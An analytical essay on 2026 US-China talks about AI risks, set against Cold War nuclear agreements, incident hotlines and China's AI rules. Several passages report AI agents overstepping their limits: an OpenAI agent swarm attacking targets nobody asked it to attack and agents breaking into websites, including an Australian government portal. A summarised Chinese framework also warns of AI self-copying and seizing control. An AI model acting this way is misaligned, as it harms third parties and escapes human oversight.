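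Warnings can also give a rival useful information. Suppose the information in a state's reports is worth r to its rival, and the state loses whatever the rival gains, a harsh but not absurd assumption for close competitors. The state's net benefit is then 4 − r, so it should refuse if r is more than 4.

If information flows both ways, each side also gains what it learns, so leaks of equal value cancel out. But suppose the safety benefit is worth 4 to each side, and the leader reveals information worth 6 while learning something worth only 1. The leader ends up with 4 − 6 + 1 = −1, and the follower with 4 − 1 + 6 = 9. The leader would then refuse the safety exchange and the follower would be eager for it, even though both value safety equally.

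Making a weapons race safer can also make it more attractive. If only states that build can get the warnings, building becomes worth 64, and a state needs a trust level of about 0.88 instead of 0.85 before it prefers joint control. The effect is small here, and it disappears if the warnings continue under joint control.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed while still building

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, formal messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and deliver, so Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw his missiles. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct line between their capitals.

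The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline without either side giving up any warheads. It was a teletype, which printed written messages, and its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged American ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack.

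The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed on 5 August 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiators had been working on a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on instruments abroad, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and Moscow was offering no more than three. The two governments solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

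Each country carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. The ban protected people from fallout, which was a real achievement, but it did little to slow weapons development, which was largely why both governments could accept it.

Their cooperation on the Non-Proliferation Treaty went further because it restricted a capability, though mainly that of other countries. *The Path to AI Arms Control* explains that the two superpowers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from states that might threaten either of them. Moscow worried especially about West Germany. Negotiations became easier after Washington dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, which would have given West Germans a part in handling the weapons.

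In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the following year. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race, but without a deadline.

The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the agreement on nuclear accidents of 30 September 1971. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Each would also warn the other if its radars picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk, and would announce planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Both promised to maintain and improve their safeguards, but each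 decided for itself what improvements it needed, and there were no inspections.

The Soviet Union remained committed to nuclear weapons throughout these years, increasing its intercontinental missiles from roughly 100 in 1963 to about 1,500 in 1971. A state can therefore expand its arsenal quickly and still cooperate with its main rival to prevent accidents, limit testing and curb the spread of nuclear weapons.

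### Why the agreements came late

These agreements are weak evidence for early engagement. The Soviet Union had had the bomb for almost 14 years when it signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva, so the memorandum does not show how Stalin would have responded to a similar proposal in 1945.

The record of agreements before the Cuban missile crisis is also much thinner. Ten countries met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss preventing surprise attacks, but after six weeks they left without an agreement. The nuclear powers did suspend testing that year, and in 1959 they agreed to ban nuclear explosions in Antarctica, where nobody had much need for them. Diplomats had also discussed better communications between Washington and Moscow before the crisis, and after it the two governments took only eight months to agree on the hotline.

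The crisis probably persuaded leaders that a warning was worth far more than they had thought. Something similar may be necessary for AI. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that before the September 2026 summit, Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, doubted that the United States and China would agree on concrete joint steps. Jiang suggested that this "might also need some accident or crisis".

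A simpler reason for the delay is that in August 1945 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and the United States had very few, so there was little risk of an accidental explosion to discuss. Talks about specific risks become more useful as a technology matures, but talks about limits tend to become harder because both sides have spent more on the technology. Bohr's case for early talks was mainly about limits, so the later success of the hotline does not show that he was right.

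In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 proposals to slow AI down made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believes current models are informative enough for extra time to be useful. He also points to the swarm of OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

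Talks in 2026 are therefore early if they are about superintelligence, but not if they are about AI agents breaking into computers. Countries that agreed to warn each other about such agents would already have something to report, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union would have had nothing to report under a nuclear accident agreement in 1945.

### Talks as cover

A government may negotiate to gain time or to make its rival relax. The Soviet Union did something like this in 1961. It broke the pause in nuclear testing on 1 September, while test-ban negotiations were still going on, and in October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. It must have spent months preparing. The United States had said at the end of 1959 that it was free to test again, but it had continued to hold back and did not resume tests in the atmosphere until April 1962.

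American and Chinese officials suspect each other's motives in talks on AI. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 talks, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

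When one side uses talks as cover, they do the most damage if the other side gives up something valuable to keep them going. Washington gave up testing during the test moratorium but nothing comparable for the hotline. A government that fears deception can hold talks on specific risks while continuing its own work and keeping its export controls.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend something close to this. They want a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, with no discussion of export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. Their proposal limits what either side could lose, but it excludes export controls, the subject Beijing most wants to discuss. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese delegation in 2024 dismissed American concerns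 about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

China may take the subject more seriously now. Center sees more Chinese researchers worrying about these risks and the leadership discussing them more openly. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that warns about superintelligence, quotes Xi Jinping in July on the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Such public statements are easy to make, and Mao's government supported disarmament proposals while it was working towards a bomb. But even a cynical government has a reason to tell a nuclear-armed rival that a cyberattack from its territory was an accident.

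### When a safety exchange helps the rival

An AI incident report could reveal something about a company's best systems. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that how long a channel between the two countries lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and both governments would have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share.

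A useful report could be short. If an AI agent had broken into hospital computers, for example, the other country would need to know which systems were in danger and how to shut the agent out, but not how the company had trained the model. The report would still disclose that somebody had an agent capable of the attack, and perhaps a software flaw that a spy agency would like to know about. A government would have to weigh that loss of secrecy against the harm the warning could prevent.

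*The Path to AI Arms Control* points out that Washington and Moscow went beyond warnings and told each other about the practices and technologies they used to keep their weapons from rogue actors. One safety device of the period was the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from working without the right code but does not increase its explosive power.

Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents, but it would also make the model more useful to a company or an army. Since the advantages of AI show no sign of levelling off, a rival might keep benefiting from a technical improvement it learned about in a safety exchange.

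This is a good reason to keep some subjects out of the talks, particularly training methods. Tests for dangerous abilities are an intermediate case, because a test that measures whether a model can help make a weapon could also help somebody train a model to do so. Incident warnings usually reveal less, and so do rules about where to use AI, such as keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches, since a country can accept such a rule without disclosing how good its models are. Perry World House thinks cooperation may have more potential on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on issues that involve only one of them. But an outsider can't easily check how another country makes its launch decisions.

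### A rule that keeps the second country second

In 1963, about 14 months before its first nuclear test, China refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty and denounced it as a fraud. The United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground, so the ban restricted them relatively little. It would have restricted a country that had never exploded a bomb much more. China held its first test above ground, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. France, another latecomer, also stayed out of both treaties for decades.

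A rule that the leading country sees as being about risk can therefore limit the capability of a country that is behind. In the numerical example, suppose the rule brings each side a benefit of 5, but also a loss of 1 for the leader and 10 for the follower. The leader gains 4 overall and the follower loses 5, so the follower would be sensible to refuse even if it agreed entirely about the danger.

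Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China has a seventh of America's computing power, which gives Beijing some reason to worry about a freeze. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was still close enough to think it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder. VOA reports that he still thought dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

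In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China to secure a mutual deal. But China does not depend on American protection the way South Korea did, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. A new threat could also give Beijing another reason to distrust any deal that followed.

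Not all rules disadvantage the country that is behind. A duty to report a runaway AI agent would apply equally to both countries and wouldn't change their relative positions. A ban on training models larger than today's best would stop the follower from overtaking the leader and could leave the leader with a permanent advantage in computing power. China could accept the reporting duty and refuse the ban without contradicting itself.

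### Talking while trying to stay ahead

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison favoured talks although they expected neither the United States nor China to stop building AI. At the first meeting they proposed, each president would explain how he judged the risks, what he was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI and how he was keeping companies from exporting dangers. American and Chinese scientists would then advise both governments. Neither side would have to stop building to take part, so the futility argument does not apply to this meeting.

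Their wider proposal, which includes early restraints and eventually an international agency like the one for atomic energy, goes beyond what Cold War history supports. Most of the agreements they cite as precedents came after both superpowers had built large arsenals, so they support the first meeting they propose better than they support early restraints.

In November, Amodei renewed his call for the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the plan for an incident hotline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His company, Anthropic, similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls help protect their advantage in computing power.

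The Chinese reaction was hostile. In September Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and a foreign ministry spokesman answered that fearmongering would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, the telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang called it contradictory for Amodei to want China's help in slowing AI down while also wanting to hold back China's own AI. The same article quotes Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

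Xiang's criticism is weak when applied to a hotline. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the 1960s, and Moscow still agreed to the hotline and the accident warnings. The criticism is much stronger when applied to slowing AI development. Amodei would be asking Beijing to join in slowing down while Washington used chip controls to widen its lead, which is close to the deal Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject. He could try to persuade Beijing that it would be safer in second place than in an unrestrained race, but Chinese leaders would need a lot of trust in Washington to believe him.

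Xiao Qian, a specialist in international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also thinks the two countries can cooperate while they compete. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that they had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. She does not expect talks to end their rivalry, but believes the two countries could use them to manage shared risks and keep competition from turning into a crisis. As evidence of common ground, she notes that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, have begun to speak publicly about preparing for AGI.

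Xiao is much less sympathetic to Amodei's restrictions. She told Global Times that he wanted to limit Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect Anthropic's competitive position. Even so, both support talks on AI safety, and neither says the rivalry must end first.

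## What American and Chinese officials have agreed to discuss about AI risks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California. The White House said the two sides had discussed how each country handled AI safety and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and had called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

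Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their accounts of the meeting. It was the first such statement the two countries had made together.

The Lima statement required little change from either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles. It provides no way to check compliance, and it leaves open how much AI may do before a human decides. A warning system could use AI to identify incoming missiles and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little choice but to trust it. The statement restricts only one use of AI and does not limit how capable a model either country may build.

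### The three summits of 2026

Xiao recounts that Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue, but the White House had not confirmed it at the time, according to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Trump did tell Fox News that he had discussed AI with Xi. Four months later, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders had signed nothing.

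By July officials were planning a first round of talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They wanted to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the two countries' competition. The round took place during that month's trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent co-chaired the round, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *China-US AI Dialogue Begins* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for major AI emergencies and to meet again before the end of the year.

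The two presidents endorsed these results in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. Both provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange no later than November, and a communication channel for incidents. Neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

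The main difference is that the White House text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese text refers to AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, from the Romanian news site Realitatea. The White House claimed that Xi had agreed to the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). If the term had its usual technical meaning, the channel would not cover anything that has happened yet. Both governments clearly mean ordinary AI as well, but a detailed agreement would have to state this.

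Chinese officials described the aim of the dialogue in broad terms. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentioned only risks, benefits and the incident channel. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent was more specific, suggesting that the two sides could work out how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

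On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what he expected from the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

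Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". When asked what these would be, he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Realitatea attributes the same remarks to Reuters, so the quotation is probably accurate, but it is only Trump's account of the conversation. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also adopted a written declaration in Shenzhen, whose four points dealt with strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

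Bessent gave a more substantial account of the Shenzhen meeting the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of what the presidents had agreed: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

These commitments are very different. If an officer ordered an attack by a thousand drones that then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version, because a person ordered it, but violate the first, because the drones chose the targets. Either version would apply to much more than the nuclear decisions covered in Lima, and would be harder to check, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person is choosing its targets.

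The Chinese account does not make clear which version Xi accepted. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase that could cover factories and chatbots as well as armies. In its official summary, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

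| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond holding the talks | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How far AI may shape the decision |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To open a government dialogue | Its subjects |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents count, who answers and what they share |
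| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military action | What the guardrails are and which military actions count |

United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants several times. It is unclear whether the round went ahead.

### What a warning would have to contain

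The case for an incident channel became easier to make in 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines a similar incident involving sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the incident was not a deliberate attack, and thinks a hotline would help.

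A hotline would let the responsible government send a message quickly, but the other side would still have to believe it. A government that had attacked a power grid on purpose would also want to call it an accident. To be convincing, a warning would need to include something that helps the victim, such as the addresses the agent is using, the passwords it has stolen or a way to shut it down. An attacker would be reluctant to reveal these. Paul Triolo's worry about the channel is that a company may also want to keep such details secret.

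The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Cybersecurity specialists staffing it could compare technical evidence within an hour, whereas diplomats would have to find specialists first. But the specialists might not be able to reach a president who was deciding whether to retaliate.

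A crisis line can go unanswered even when it is staffed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. An incident channel would be of little use if Beijing felt free to ignore it when relations were bad.

The investor Stephen Wu asked in comments to AFP whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. Each would call for a different arrangement. Criminals probably use AI in so many intrusions that reporting them all would make the serious ones hard to spot. A company whose model was stolen might suspect the Chinese government, and Washington would then be unlikely to use the channel to warn Beijing. A market crash would concern central banks, which can already contact one another.

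Bessent thinks each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This works reasonably well for an agent that a company runs on its own computers, but less well for the many Chinese models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, DeepSeek or Alibaba would not know about the attack and so could not report it. The Cold War agreement on nuclear accidents avoided this problem because each government had custody of its own warheads.

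### The talks and the chip dispute

China has suspended safety talks over other disputes before. It cancelled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest against American arms sales to the island. The new American chip rule of 16 November 2026, which limited Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, gave Beijing an obvious opportunity to suspend talks on AI too.

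Beijing did not take it. On 17 November Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemned the American measures, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The next day Xi broke with decades of protocol by greeting Trump at the airport. When they met, Xi said that disagreements that could not be resolved at once should be "managed constructively". The Chinese summary of the meeting still promised cooperation on AI, and on 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin described the next round as due that month.

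China's decision to continue is useful evidence on the futility argument, because the Chinese government kept talking about AI risks while under fresh pressure over technology it badly wanted. However, it had other reasons to be friendly. The trade truce was due to expire in January, and Chinese officials wanted Trump's help against the people in his administration who favoured tighter controls. Xi might have continued the AI dialogue mainly to protect the rest of the relationship.

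Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the trade negotiations, whereas diplomats and technology officials ran the Geneva talks. The Straits Times reports that Bessent's department helped to draft the November chip rule. In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent discussed both human control of weapons and a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200. Bessent also argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

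According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written around the time of the May summit, the advantage of using trade officials is that they meet often and their channel has been relatively stable. The analysis predicts the dialogue will lean towards trade matters, particularly export controls and the governance of models. That would suit Beijing, which already wanted to discuss export controls in Geneva.

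Tying the AI dialogue to the trade talks could harm the incident channel. Trade negotiators seek something in return for each concession, as they have with minerals and chip restrictions. A warning about a runaway agent helps both sides, so neither should have to offer something in return for it. If negotiators come to treat warnings as concessions, one side may withhold them during a tariff dispute, when a misunderstanding would be especially dangerous. The dialogue could also lapse if the trade truce does.

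### Neither side is offering to slow down

Beijing has been publicly hostile to proposals for slowing frontier AI, at least when they came from Amodei. A Foreign Ministry spokesman accused him of fearmongering in September. The ministry prefers rules made through the United Nations. When a reporter asked Guo on 28 September whether a dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he replied that the UN should be the main channel and that any system should be fair and equitable. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he still welcomed the bilateral talks, on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

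This position has practical advantages for China. Most UN members have no frontier laboratories, want access to AI more than limits on it, and are potential customers for Chinese models. A slow global process would also leave Chinese companies free to catch up. In his answer, Guo neither rejected nor proposed limits on AI.

Trump has been at least as firm. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts his public statements with what his officials were discussing. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said "Frankly, I won't allow that" about strong regulations to control superintelligence.

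As far as published accounts show, the United States has not asked China to stop or slow its AI development in any of these talks. Chinese officials have agreed to discuss risks on terms that leave both countries free to keep developing AI. How they would respond to a serious offer of mutual limits is unknown, because the American president does not want to make one.

Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump is more willing to approve the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire thinks China's hope of catching up makes the country harder to cooperate with. If both are right, American enthusiasm for the talks may fade as Chinese models improve.

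### China's own rules on AI risks

The Chinese government's domestic policies suggest that it has some reasons of its own to discuss AI risks, though most of its binding rules deal with other dangers. It might still discuss them only because Washington wants to, or because the subject gives it another chance to complain about chips.

In September 2024 a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warns that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that a future system might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. Both dangers also worry American researchers. The committee revised the framework a year later and added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles.

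The framework is guidance for developers and officials and carries no penalties. A laboratory could ignore its passages on loss of control without breaking any law. The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024 are not legally binding either. The companies promised, among other things, to have teams test their models for weaknesses.

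China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023. Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association during an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It brings together existing organisations such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so foreign institutes have somebody to talk to. But it is not a regulator and can't make a company hand over a model. The British institute also relies on companies' cooperation, but it employs a large technical staff to test the models it receives, while the Chinese association depends on its members' laboratories.

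China's binding rules are stricter than its safety guidance, but they focus on what chatbots tell the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to assess the security of public-facing services that could influence opinion and register them with the authorities. The internet regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should test for, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system. The others cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list does not include an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody make a biological weapon.

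For the test, a company must prepare a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in a set it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent in a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss those subjects.

Chinese companies already have staff who test models for political obedience before release, and regulators expect to see the results. These tests are poor evidence that the government worries about catastrophes, but it could add dangerous abilities to the list of risks without first having to persuade companies to accept testing.

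In Caixin's *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Bessent's plan for comparing tests. This exchange could be useful even though the two countries' tests measure different things. Each side might learn how the other decides that a model has passed and who can stop a release, without handing over its own test questions.

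The biggest gap in the Chinese rules is that the Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company keeps for research or internal use and does not offer to the public. So an agent that its developer never had to register could break into another country's computers during training and cause an international incident.

China's rules on reporting incidents leave a similar gap. Since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. A Chinese hospital would probably have to report a damaging attack by an AI agent, whoever had built the agent. But if a Chinese laboratory's agent attacked an American hospital, the laboratory might not have to report it, because its own network would still be working normally. Beijing therefore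 could not count on hearing about attacks it would need to warn Washington about.
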